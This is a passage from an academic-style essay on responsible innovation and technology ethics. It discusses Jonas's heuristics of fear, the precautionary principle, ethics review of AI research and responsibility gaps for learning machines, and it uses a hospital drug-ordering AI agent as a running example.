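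Reflexivity means examining one's own purposes and assumptions. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study, distinguishes reflecting within a professional framework from reflecting on the framework itself. One interviewee was concerned with validation, auditing and data quality. Another, whose career had been in commercial technology, admitted to "a lot of blind spots" about the communities affected. An engineer might check whether the agent forecasts demand accurately without asking whether the shortages come from purchasing rules that no software can fix. Reflection on the framework itself was most visible in interviewees who had worked in several settings or had regular contact with affected people, so the developer might benefit from hiring a hospital pharmacist. Genus and Stirling add that private reflection is not enough, because outsiders need to be able to see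 and challenge the assumptions.

Inclusion means bringing in patients, pharmacists, wholesalers and others while their views can still affect the design. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025 and found that companies had begun to involve users more, but usually after finishing the core features. In every health-care study they reviewed, privacy and compliance rules made it difficult for developers to share data with clinicians. Doctors and pharmacists also had little time for design sessions. Before the design was settled, the developer of the ordering agent would probably have to pay hospitals to release a pharmacist for several days.

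Responsiveness is the capacity to change an innovation's shape or direction as circumstances and public values change, and the other three parts achieve little without it. The developer and the hospital could agree before a trial to stop the agent if three deliveries of a critical drug were late in one month. To be able to enforce the agreement, the hospital would also have to keep staff who could order by hand.

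René von Schomberg, who worked on research policy at the European Commission, had defined responsible innovation differently in 2011, as a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another so that the results are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. The four-part framework mainly covers how to make decisions, whereas von Schomberg also specifies standards that the product should meet. This helps because a company could consult everyone and still build something harmful. But somebody has to decide what is desirable. Von Schomberg appeals to values that Europeans share, but Genus and Stirling doubt how far anyone can assume such agreement. For example, patients and finance managers may all want an efficient hospital and still disagree about whether to accept more shortages in return for lower costs.

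The European Union's work on AI shows how responsible innovation can go wrong. Hedlund (2022), in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, examined documents from the process that led to the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law. The EU's approach to responsible innovation calls for wide public engagement, but people from the AI industry dominated the expert group. Hedlund concludes that competition was the primary value throughout. The EU made designers and other technical experts responsible for building ethics into AI, but did not settle which values they should build in or how to choose them.

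### The balloon test that never took place

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice was a British project called SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering. Its researchers studied whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. They planned a small outdoor test in which they would pump 150 litres of water through a one-kilometre hose held up by a balloon. The project had a grant of £1.6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, according to Cressey's May 2012 news report *Canceled*.

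The balloon test was physically harmless. Matt Watson, the lead scientist, said it would release about two bathtubs of water over a deserted field. An ordinary safety review would have raised few objections. But people were concerned about the technology that the balloon might lead to, and the research council imposed a stage-gate, a checkpoint that the team could clear only with enough public consultation before going further.

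The team never cleared the stage-gate, and in May 2012 they called off the test. In statements collected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Watson explained that no international agreement governed such research and that even a harmless demonstration felt premature to him, though many colleagues disagreed. He was also uncomfortable about a patent application for the delivery technology. The applicants were Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, and Peter Davidson, who had been a mentor at the workshop where SPICE originated. They had filed it before anyone proposed the project, but most of the team heard the details only a year after the work began. Davidson told Cressey that the council knew he might have intellectual property and that he had stayed out of the workshop's discussions of SPICE. Cressey reports no suggestion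 that anyone acted improperly.

Watson thought discussing all this properly would take so long that the test would no longer be useful to the project. Hunt said more bluntly that the council had "taken a very long time" and the team was fed up with waiting. The team instead flew kites, without water, to see how wind affected the string, and continued the modelling and laboratory work.

The stage-gate affected the researchers' actions, which many ethics procedures fail to do. Peter Cox, who had led the workshop, said that failing to clear it was sufficient reason to postpone the trial. But the stage-gate was not the only influence. Funding rules already required people to declare conflicts of interest, and the trial was cancelled partly because time was running out. Stopping one test also has much less effect than steering a technology's development.

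Hunt made a more general objection. He expected geoengineering to be cheap enough that some country would eventually try it without asking anyone, so he wanted careful research done well in advance. That is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker reason to test outdoors before the consultation was complete. The delay did little harm in this case, since another scientist, John Shepherd, described the balloon as an optional extra. Delay could do much more harm elsewhere. If the ordering agent would prevent shortages, each extra month of review would harm patients. A reviewing body should therefore have a deadline and say beforehand what evidence would satisfy it.

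### Many hands, and the fear of blame

In *Varieties of responsibility* (2018), van de Poel and Sand examine two difficulties with giving innovators such duties. First, so many people contribute to an innovation, and its effects are so hard to predict, that it is unclear which innovator should be responsible for what. Second, innovators who expect to be blamed for every failure of a product become less willing to learn about its defects, and they cannot correct defects they don't know about.

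To deal with the uncertainty about who owes what, van de Poel and Sand suggest that innovators, like the resident who wanted safer traffic, may take on more responsibility than anyone could demand of them. Innovators can also be responsible for how they innovate, as well as for the results. Responsibility for the process is the more useful idea, because the developer of the ordering agent can guarantee that someone reads the hospitals' fault reports every week, even though it cannot guarantee the agent's effects in ten years. Voluntary duties are less reliable, because the least careful companies are also the least likely to take them on.

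Hedlund discusses several principles for assigning duties without waiting for volunteers. The duties could go to whoever contributed to the problem, whoever benefits from the technology, or whoever is in a position to act. The last principle assigns duties most clearly in the hospital case, because only the developer can compare faults across hundreds of hospitals and only each hospital can keep its own reserve of drugs.

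Van de Poel and Sand argue that different kinds of responsibility serve different purposes and need not conflict. An employer can require staff to explain a mistake without punishing them for it. Many hospitals have tried this with incident reporting, where staff describe errors and near misses so that others can learn from them.

*Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* reports a survey asking nurses what would encourage them to report their own contact with patients' blood. An explicit no-blame policy was chosen by 59.1%, confidential or anonymous reporting by 58.6%, and a shorter form by 48.7%. Only 4.3% said that nothing would change their behaviour. The article also cites a hospital where incident reports rose by 33.6% after managers introduced an anonymous, confidential electronic system. But according to the article, evidence on particular measures to make staff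 feel safe speaking up remains mixed.

*Effects of a special continuous quality improvement in nursing* found a statistically significant increase in nurses' reports of adverse events after a hospital introduced direct reporting without punishment. The hospital also set up a team to improve the quality of nursing, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

An increase in reports might also mean that staff were making more mistakes. *Voluntary Neonatal Medication Incident Reporting* provides better evidence that reporting can reduce harm. It describes a neonatal unit with an anonymous, non-punitive reporting system. After the unit changed several procedures, staff recorded fewer injuries caused by treatment, including fewer drug errors. One important change limited handwritten prescriptions to emergencies. The before-and-after comparison covered only one unit and other causes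 are possible, but it shows how reports could lead to safer care.

A promise not to punish people may take years to work. In *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, some long-serving nurses still associated reporting with blame because of an old paper system. Regulators can also discourage reporting. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) note in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* that English regulators used such reports to assess hospital safety. A hospital where staff reported every near miss could then look more dangerous than one where staff kept quiet. The developer of the ordering agent would have the same reason to keep quiet if a regulator ranked companies by the number of faults they disclosed.

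Together, these studies support van de Poel and Sand's view that people report more when they fear punishment less. But they don't justify refusing to answer to patients. A hospital could protect a pharmacist who reports an honest mistake and still tell the family what happened and compensate them. A strict liability rule would make this easier. The protection should not extend to someone who deliberately hides a fault.

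### Does it change anything?

Even supporters of responsible innovation have admitted that it is vague. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues wrote in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that it "lacks definition and clarity, both in concept and practice". A company can exploit this vagueness by calling almost any consultation responsible. Genus and Stirling object more specifically that funders and companies often use the approach to decide how to carry out an innovation they have already chosen, without considering alternatives. They also find that writers on the subject tend to neglect accountability, and that some even describe its effects on innovators as "traumatic".

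The complaint about accountability is more serious than the one about vagueness. A hospital can fix vagueness by writing down a rule for stopping the ordering agent, and an inspector can check whether anyone followed it. But the rule is useless if nobody can hold the developer accountable for ignoring it.

Deng and colleagues found some real changes in AI companies. In early studies, many practitioners did not test for unfair treatment of different groups, or did so only after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, more of them have described established procedures, and some companies count good documentation in performance reviews. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners worried that it was turning into box-ticking, and some studies described companies adopting fairness tools mainly for public relations.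 Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and only two of the studies included controlled experiments, so it shows much more about how people in the industry see their work than about whether their products do less harm.

Better tools may not help if people see no use for them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve a technology organisation's responsible-AI templates, checklists and audits. After joining meetings and interviewing staff, the researchers found that the bigger obstacle was practitioners' resistance to using these tools. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) describes a similar problem in research. Few authors wrote such statements, and those who did often failed to engage with the ethics of their own work. The paper argues that checklists encourage researchers to see the statements as bureaucracy.

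The most direct evidence comes from Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, who compared successive versions of the same papers. At ICLR, a leading AI conference, reviewers can flag a submission for ethical concerns. Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn, and traced 446 of those to later public versions. They then read each pair to see what the researchers had done about the concern:

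| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the readers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a new discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In some of the 76 papers with real changes, researchers added safety evaluations, obtained consent or removed information identifying people. Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and noticed that researchers often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after the rejection.

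The true effect could be larger or smaller than 17%, because the sample omits researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag, and some who changed their methods may have had other reasons. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who relies on ethics review at publication. By then researchers have collected their data and run most of their experiments, so they have reached the stage of Collingridge's dilemma when change is difficult. Nishi and colleagues recommend reviewing projects earlier and requiring researchers to disclose previous flags when they resubmit.

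Earlier reviewers would still need some power over the project. SPICE's funder could withhold money for the balloon, whereas an ICLR reviewer loses all influence once a paper is rejected. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in companies often win support for responsible-AI work by pointing to legal requirements or to customers who have asked for it. An engineer who wants another month to test the ordering agent with pharmacists is more likely to get it if the hospitals won't buy the agent without the results.

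## Should the worse forecast decide?

An engineer who asks for another month of testing has to say what harm it might prevent, and a colleague may predict that nothing will go wrong. Under Jonas's heuristics of fear, people should act on the worse forecast when such a disagreement concerns the survival of humanity. Critics of similar rules reply that delay can also harm people, so a strict demand for caution could forbid every choice, including waiting.

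### Learning to fear for strangers

Jonas starts with two duties. The first is to picture the harm a technology might eventually do. People who have lived through a flood know what to fear from a weak dam, but nobody has experienced the worst effects of a new technology, and history may contain nothing similar, so people have to imagine those effects deliberately.

Jonas does not expect the picture to be a reliable prediction, because nature and society are too complex to calculate, people behave in surprising ways, and nobody can foresee later inventions. But a mere possibility can still reveal what is worth protecting. One of his examples is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a population that its rulers have bred and drugged into contentment. Even readers who think this future unlikely can realise that they value something its people have lost.

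The second duty is to let this picture of the future move us. Thomas Hobbes based his political theory on the fear of violent death, which nobody has to learn. The fate of people centuries from now doesn't frighten anyone in that way. In his 1972 lecture, Jonas thought that fear didn't work for such distant dangers and that only awe of the sacred could replace it, though he doubted that religion still had enough influence. By 1979 he had concluded that people could train themselves to feel a less selfish kind of fear.

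Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that fear can be a duty even though nobody can feel afraid on command, because people can at least choose what to imagine. Aristotle thought that fear came from imagining a future evil, and that imagination was partly under our control. A minister who feels no fear of buried nuclear waste can still picture a family digging a well at the site in three thousand years.

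Jonas did not recommend panic. In a passage that Ferguson quotes, he calls the heuristics of fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for what is good, but not the last. He also says that what people fear most is not necessarily what most deserves to be feared.

### Why the bad forecast gets priority

The rule appears in *The Imperative of Responsibility* under the heading "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis". Under it, the prophecy of doom should get "greater heed than the prophecy of bliss", as quoted in TheCollector's *Hans Jonas on Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Jonas limits the rule to matters that could end in a catastrophe for humanity. He thinks people need it because uncertainty lets anyone who profits from a technology choose the most favourable forecast, or say that nobody knows enough to give up a benefit that is certain.

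Jonas first compares a large technological change to a shot at a target, which can miss in countless ways but hit in only one. Evolution can withstand failures because it works through small changes, and only the few that succeed persist, whereas modern technology compresses many small steps into a few enormous ones. The comparison is only partly convincing. Engineers don't choose designs at random, and most bridges stay up although there are countless ways to build one that would fall down. The comparison applies better to a system that nobody can test at full scale before using it.

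Jonas next argues that people lose the freedom to correct their mistakes. They choose the first step freely, but its results then push them towards the second and third. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma. Jonas adds that the pace of technology leaves less and less time for corrections.

The last argument concerns what people could lose. Evolution has produced beings who can recognise truth, judge what is valuable and act freely. Anyone who claims to be wise enough to redesign human nature is relying on these abilities, and so admits that human nature is already good enough to preserve. Jonas considers this inheritance infinitely valuable, a claim that depends on his disputed argument that nature contains value. The argument works best against someone who wants to remake human beings, and gives little reason to oppose a company that wants to sell hospitals better software.

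Jonas applies the rule only to possible catastrophes that are serious and sufficiently well founded, as opposed to a pessimist's fantasies. But he gives no test for telling the two apart.

### What nobody may stake

Jonas then asks what people may gamble with when they act. They cannot avoid risking other people's interests, since even a careful driver puts pedestrians in some danger. But they may not take such risks carelessly or for trivial ends, and they may never risk everything another person has for their own advantage.

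Jonas allows a statesman to risk the existence of his nation only to avert a supreme evil, for example by going to war against an invader who would enslave it. A statesman may never take that risk to win a splendid future, because people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. The exception for averting evil does not cover most new technology, because its makers are usually trying to improve a life that is already tolerable.

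Jonas argues that even a statesman trying to save his country may not use a weapon that could destroy all of humanity. When he risks only his own country, he can assume that his fellow citizens would agree and that other people will still be alive if he fails, but nobody can assume that future generations would agree never to exist. Jonas concludes that people must never risk the existence or the essential nature of humanity as a whole. He compares this to choosing an imperfect treatment that relieves a patient's symptoms over a promising cure that might kill the patient.

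The comparison leaves out the patient who will die without the cure. Suppose a plague would certainly kill everyone, and the only vaccine had a small chance of making everyone infertile. Read literally, Jonas's ban would rule out the vaccine. But he makes an exception for the statesman because people may risk everything to save what they cannot do without, and that reason would allow the vaccine. The second reading is more sensible, because refusing the vaccine would end humanity. But it also gives anyone who wants to build something dangerous a reason to claim that their invention will save humanity from something worse.

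### Is this Pascal's wager?

The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it was rational to bet that God exists. A believer gives up some brief pleasures for a chance at eternal happiness, which an unbeliever risks losing. Since that happiness is infinitely valuable, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite loss. Jonas's rule looks similar, because it also lets one enormous possibility outweigh everything else.

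Jonas admits that his rule resembles Pascal's bet but thinks that only his rule succeeds. He argues that even a short earthly life is infinitely valuable compared with nothing, so someone who sacrifices it for an eternity that may not exist could also suffer an infinite loss. Jonas's rule protects something that already exists. It compares a wholly unacceptable outcome in this world with more or less acceptable ones, and it is based on people's duty to others, whereas Pascal appeals to each person's own advantage.

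The moral difference is real, but it does not remove the mathematical problem. Jonas writes of infinite losses against finite gains, which makes any probability of loss above zero decisive. Pascal's critics point out that there might also be a god who punishes believers, which would put an infinite loss on both sides. Similarly, an advanced AI system might destroy humanity, but without it humanity might lack the means to stop a plague. Jonas can avoid this deadlock only by insisting that the threat be well founded. That requires at least a rough judgment of how likely the threat is, so he still needs probability.

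### One decision under three rules

Suppose the developer of the AI agent that orders hospital drugs can release it nationwide now or spend another year testing it. Each unit of value stands for 100 patients spared lasting harm. Delay is worth 7 and a successful immediate release is worth 10, so waiting means that 300 patients suffer harm that a successful release would have prevented. Immediate release has a 0.99 probability of success and a 0.01 probability of a disaster that causes a loss *L*.

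The usual method in economics is to choose the option with the highest expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. For immediate release this is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × *L*, or 9.9 − 0.01*L*. That is more than 7 as long as *L* is below 290, or fewer than 29,000 patients harmed.

A more cautious method, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is best. The worst result of delay is 7 and the worst result of release is −*L*, so delay is always the maximin choice here. This would be true even if the possible loss were 1 and its probability were one in a billion.

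| Loss in a disaster | Expected value | Maximin | Jonas's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Release (8.9 against 7) | Delay | Does not apply |
| 1,000 | Delay (−0.1 against 7) | Delay | Does not apply |
| The end of humanity | Depends on the number someone assigns to the loss | Delay | Delay, if the threat is well founded |

Maximin is too timid for ordinary decisions, since anyone who followed it consistently would never cross a road to buy bread. Jonas avoids this problem by leaving ordinary losses, even very large ones, to ordinary judgment. But his rule would not clearly cover a disaster that killed half of humanity, which hardly anyone would want to treat as an ordinary loss.

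We can use expected value to choose in every row if somebody supplies the numbers. With a loss of 1,000, release is better only if the chance of disaster is below 3 in 1,010, or about 0.3%. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 1%, the decision depends on which of them is right. Testing may not settle that, because even if the true chance were 0.3%, about one in twenty runs of 1,000 independent trials would pass without a disaster. A hospital can run 1,000 simulated orders in an afternoon, but nobody can release a technology nationwide 1,000 times. Pellizzoni's point that people can fully test some technologies only by using them applies to expected value as much as to Weber's ethic.

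### The precautionary principle and its victims

Governments have adopted a milder rule than Jonas's, the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, went further. It called for precautions whenever an activity threatened health or the environment, and for those who proposed the activity to bear the burden of proof.

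Dinneen (2014) writes in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that scholars generally accept that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, though he never mentioned it explicitly. Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, thinks Jonas's ethics and the principle differ more than they seem to. The principle recommends provisional measures, which officials adjust as scientists learn more. A ministry might suspend a pesticide and allow it again after five years of reassuring studies. Jonas believed that uncertainty about the distant future would never go away, so the duty he describes is permanent. Guillaume considers the official principle too weak for the dangers people now face, but concedes that Jonas's version is harder to put into practice democratically.

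The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). His target was the strong version, and his argument has four steps:

1. The principle applies whenever an activity might do serious harm, even if the evidence is weak.
2. Where it applies, it forbids the activity.
3. In most important decisions every option might do serious harm, including the option of doing nothing.
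4. The principle therefore forbids every option and cannot guide anyone.

In the hospital case, a regulator who blocks the agent because a fault could harm patients must also consider the 300 patients whom another year of shortages would harm. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give advice only because people overlook some risks. They feel losses more than missed gains, and they fear dangers they can easily picture. Newspapers will report a death caused by new software, but probably not one caused by the software coming a year late.

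Sunstein warns that strong emotions make people neglect how unlikely a disaster is. This is a difficulty for Jonas, who asks people to picture disasters as vividly as they can. But Jonas was trying to correct a different bias. Ferguson notes that Jonas's book ends with an allusion to Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more prone to. A deliberate effort to fear for strangers in the distant future may improve people's judgment if they care too little about those strangers, but it will worsen their judgment if they already overestimate the danger.

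Jonas also considered whether a government might have to deceive people for their own good, as in Plato's "noble lie". Dinneen reads these remarks as a warning meant to make people change their ways while they still have a choice. Even as a warning, the idea is dangerous, because citizens cannot check whether a threat is well founded if officials may invent or exaggerate it. The requirement that a threat be well founded is all that keeps Jonas's rule from applying to every imaginable disaster.

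### Three replies to Sunstein

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner denies the first step. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he restricts the worst-case rule to situations that meet three conditions, which he takes mainly from John Rawls: the decision-makers cannot rely on any estimate of the probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in a result they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that nobody can stop a project by imagining an absurd disaster.

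The hospital decision does not meet these conditions. The developer has an estimate of the probability, and the extra 3 units stand for 300 people who would care a great deal. The conditions fit better if a company wants to accept an unknown chance of global disaster to make slightly more convenient phones. AI is a harder case because its developers also hope it will cure diseases. Jonas's remark that people can live without the supreme good is true of humanity, but someone dying of cancer can't live without the cure. Gardiner's second condition therefore leaves much of the dispute about AI open, though it shows what the two sides would have to settle.

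Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), rejects the third step. He thinks that anyone who uses the principle must first specify how serious a harm has to be and how much evidence is enough. They must then apply the same version of the principle to the precaution itself, and accept the precaution only if that version does not forbid it. Many precautions pass this test. For example, a version that forbids anything with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe might forbid burning coal without limit but would allow a moderate tax on coal.

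Steel calls this requirement consistency. He combines it with efficiency, which means preferring the precaution that does the least damage of its own, and calls the two together proportionality. Suppose a serious harm in the hospital case is a loss of at least 100. Immediate release could lead to a disaster with a loss of 1,000, which is serious, while waiting loses only 3, so the principle permits delay. But the developer might also release the agent only to hospitals that keep a reserve of drugs. If this had a 99% chance of gaining 8 and a 1% chance of losing 20, its expected value would be about 7.7. It would avoid the serious harm and help more patients than waiting. Under maximin, the developer would still wait the year.

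But somebody has to choose the standard for serious harm. If it were set at 2 units, both release and delay would meet it, and Sunstein's deadlock would return. Steel's answer is therefore strongest where one danger is much larger than the others.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson disputes the second step. In *How Extreme Is the Precautionary Principle?* (2020), he argues that the definitions of the principle in European Union documents and international treaties are guidelines for acting when scientific evidence is incomplete, not instructions to ban whatever might be harmful. A toxicologist may rightly want more data before publishing that a chemical causes cancer, even when a regulator already has enough to ban it from baby bottles.

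Hansson is right about the official texts, but his modest version of the precautionary principle gives less guidance. He accepts that when two top priorities compete, people need other principles as well. In the hospital case, both options endanger patients, so the principle would require the regulator to take early signs of a fault seriously, but it wouldn't settle whether to block the release.

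Sunstein's argument defeats the blunt principle he set out to attack, but it does not rule out special caution about catastrophes. He accepts this, and in the same book he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for extreme dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. He would also weigh what the precautions would cost. He and Gardiner hold similar views on such dangers.

### How good have the forecasts been?

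If people are usually too hopeful about technology, a rule that favours bad forecasts could correct the error. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested the opposite suspicion, that governments keep reacting to dangers that don't exist. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, they examined 88 cases that various writers had called false alarms. They accepted only four as cases in which governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to be real. In one of the four, people died as a result of the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

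Many of the other 84 cases were real risks or remained undecided, and in some nobody had regulated anything. This weakens the claim that precaution usually responds to imaginary dangers. But Hansen and Tickner began with a list of suspected false alarms, not with all warnings, so their figures cannot show how often warnings come true.

Warnings are also hard to judge because people act on them. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas as saying it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists after a disaster failed to happen. A prophecy of doom is meant to prevent the disaster it predicts. If a hospital keeps a reserve because someone warned of late deliveries, and then has no shortage, that does not show the warning was wrong. But Jonas's defence works only if someone acted on the warning. If hospitals that ignored it had no shortage either, the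 person who gave it should reconsider.

Most of the AI forecasts that people have been able to score are about what the systems can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says readers would have done well to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18.

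Todd made the same mistake himself. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by 2030, and many critics accused him of believing company leaders' hype. Yet when he projected existing trends to the end of 2026, he underestimated what AI would be able to do.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a small scorecard that had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses were predictions for 2025: that AI would be smarter than any human, that it would write 90% of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce. These results are compatible with Todd's, though they seem to conflict, because the site selects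 the most publicized predictions, several of them from company leaders, and counts a forecast as a miss even if it comes true a few months late.

In the remaining failed forecast, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, uses Hinton's admission of error to argue against gloomy predictions about AI in general. One forecast about one profession can't support so broad a conclusion, but it does illustrate Sunstein's point that precautions have victims. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice as a precaution against training young doctors for nothing, patients would now be waiting longer to have their scans read.

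### Caution or humility?

The possibility of error in a forecast can seem like a reason for caution in itself. In the hospital decision with a possible loss of 100, the expected value is 8.9 for release and 7 for waiting. But if the estimated 1% chance of disaster could be wrong by a factor of ten, so that the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average is about 5%. The expected value of release then falls to about 4.4, and the developer should wait.

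But the estimate of the benefits could be equally wrong. If the agent is equally likely to do ten times as much good as estimated or a tenth as much, and the two errors are unrelated, the average value of delay rises to about 35 and that of release to about 43, so the developer should now release it. Being unsure about everything is a reason for humility, but it doesn't by itself favour delay or release.

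Caution needs a further reason, and the best one is Jonas's argument about lost freedom. If people can still have the benefit next year but can never undo the harm, waiting keeps both choices open. The 300 patients harmed during a year's delay show that some benefits are lost by waiting, so the argument is strongest where a delay would do little harm or the loss would be total. In such cases it is reasonable to let a well-founded bad forecast outweigh an equally well-founded good one. Jonas goes further and says that no possible benefit could count against such a risk, but the example of the plague and the vaccine is a good reason not to go that far.

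Todd's evidence does not show that the worst forecasts about AI are right. Systems that improve faster than expected may bring cures sooner as well as dangers. But people who counted on having several years to prepare may have only one, which matters most for harms they could not repair. A regulator can allow for this by tying safeguards to what a system can do instead of to a date. For example, it could require stricter tests once a system reached a certain score on a test of dangerous skills. The requirement would take effect in time if progress were fast, without making developers run the stricter tests years too early if it were slow. The regulator would still need evidence about actual harm to set the score, which forecasts of AI's general progress cannot provide.

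## Can anyone be blamed for what a learning machine does?

A learning system can pass every test a regulator sets and still cause harm that nobody predicted. The people who made, bought and approved it may then all have an excuse. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that such cases would become common and that existing ideas of responsibility could not deal with them. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right and, if so, how much it matters.

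### Why nobody might be to blame

Matthias starts from the usual view that people are to blame only for what they could foresee and control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine tells users what it will do, which gives them control over it. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles burn. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

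Matthias next argues that the makers of learning machines lose this control. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can inspect it and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Engineers can only give it test cases and watch what it does.

Some systems also keep learning after they are sold. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that adapt to traffic by trial and error. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they should learn to wait there, then change back afterwards. The manufacturer has to permit errors, because the lifts cannot adapt without them. If a lift then leaves an executive stranded for half an hour and an important deal is lost, the manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

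Users often lack control too, because the machine has more information than they do or acts too fast for them to intervene. Matthias's example is a program that checks patients for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to check each diagnosis would defeat its purpose. The programmers have made sure it rarely misses a cancer, so it wrongly diagnoses some healthy people. Matthias thinks the programmers have done their best and cannot justly be held responsible for those errors, provided that everyone knew the program's limits.

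His last premise is that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. He concludes that society will have to live with harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. When The Irish Times (2023) asked him about the problem almost two decades later, he said it still had no accepted solution and the gap was widening.

The argument depends on how precisely people must be able to foresee a harm. Matthias considers the objection that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts go wrong, but rejects it because a statistic does not guarantee that no error will occur. But we often blame people for risks they could foresee only in general. We blame a drunk driver for hitting a pedestrian, even though the driver could not have known which pedestrian the car would hit, or whether it would hit anyone. Likewise, the developer of the AI agent that orders hospital drugs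 can prepare for about 100 failures in a million orders if it knows that one order in 10,000 goes wrong, even though it doesn't know which ones will fail.

### Weapons that find their own targets

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. If such a weapon commits an atrocity, its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong people, and the officer who sent it into battle did not choose the victims. Punishing the weapon would be meaningless. Sparrow drew a firmer conclusion than Matthias. He held that armies should not use these weapons, because a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it.

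*The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), a Jacobin interview with Sparrow, is about weapons that armies already use with little human oversight. Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that their operators could no longer control. The drones' makers had trained them to target fuel canisters, and some were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

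Somebody chose fuel canisters as targets, and somebody launched drones towards a place where civilians were likely to be, with no way to call them back. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. When the danger is this obvious, the people who launched the weapon are to blame even if they could not predict its flight path. On Sparrow's reasoning, it may be hard to blame anyone for the drone's last error, because no operator steered it towards those three people. That argument is more convincing when a weapon with a long record of hitting only soldiers suddenly fails in a way nobody had reason to expect.

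### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Matthias and Sparrow were concerned only with blame. They distinguish four things that may be missing, which the hospital case can illustrate:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who did wrong and has no valid excuse | The developer, the hospital and the regulator each have a good excuse |
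| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | A pharmacist cannot tell a patient why the agent ordered so little |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The regulator cannot justify its approval because the developer keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know what they should prevent and are able and willing to do so | Everyone assumes that someone else is watching for late deliveries |

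These gaps also arise in large organisations where many people contribute to a decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on American states that hired private contractors to automate welfare decisions. Some contractors could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes. Simpler software would not have helped if the contractor still refused to explain it.

The gap in active responsibility concerns forward-looking duties. It can arise because people do not recognise a duty. A manager may believe that her product benefits the public and that its effects on users' privacy are not her concern. The gap can also arise because people recognise a duty but cannot meet it. A soldier may know the laws of war but have little training with a new AI weapon and find it hard to resist pressure from superiors to misuse it.

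This is probably the easiest of the four gaps to close, because it exists before anyone is hurt. The hospital can name one person to compare orders with deliveries and give that person training and time for the work. This also makes a culpability gap less likely, because someone with a clear task and the means to do it has fewer excuses for neglecting it.

### Releasing the machine is a choice

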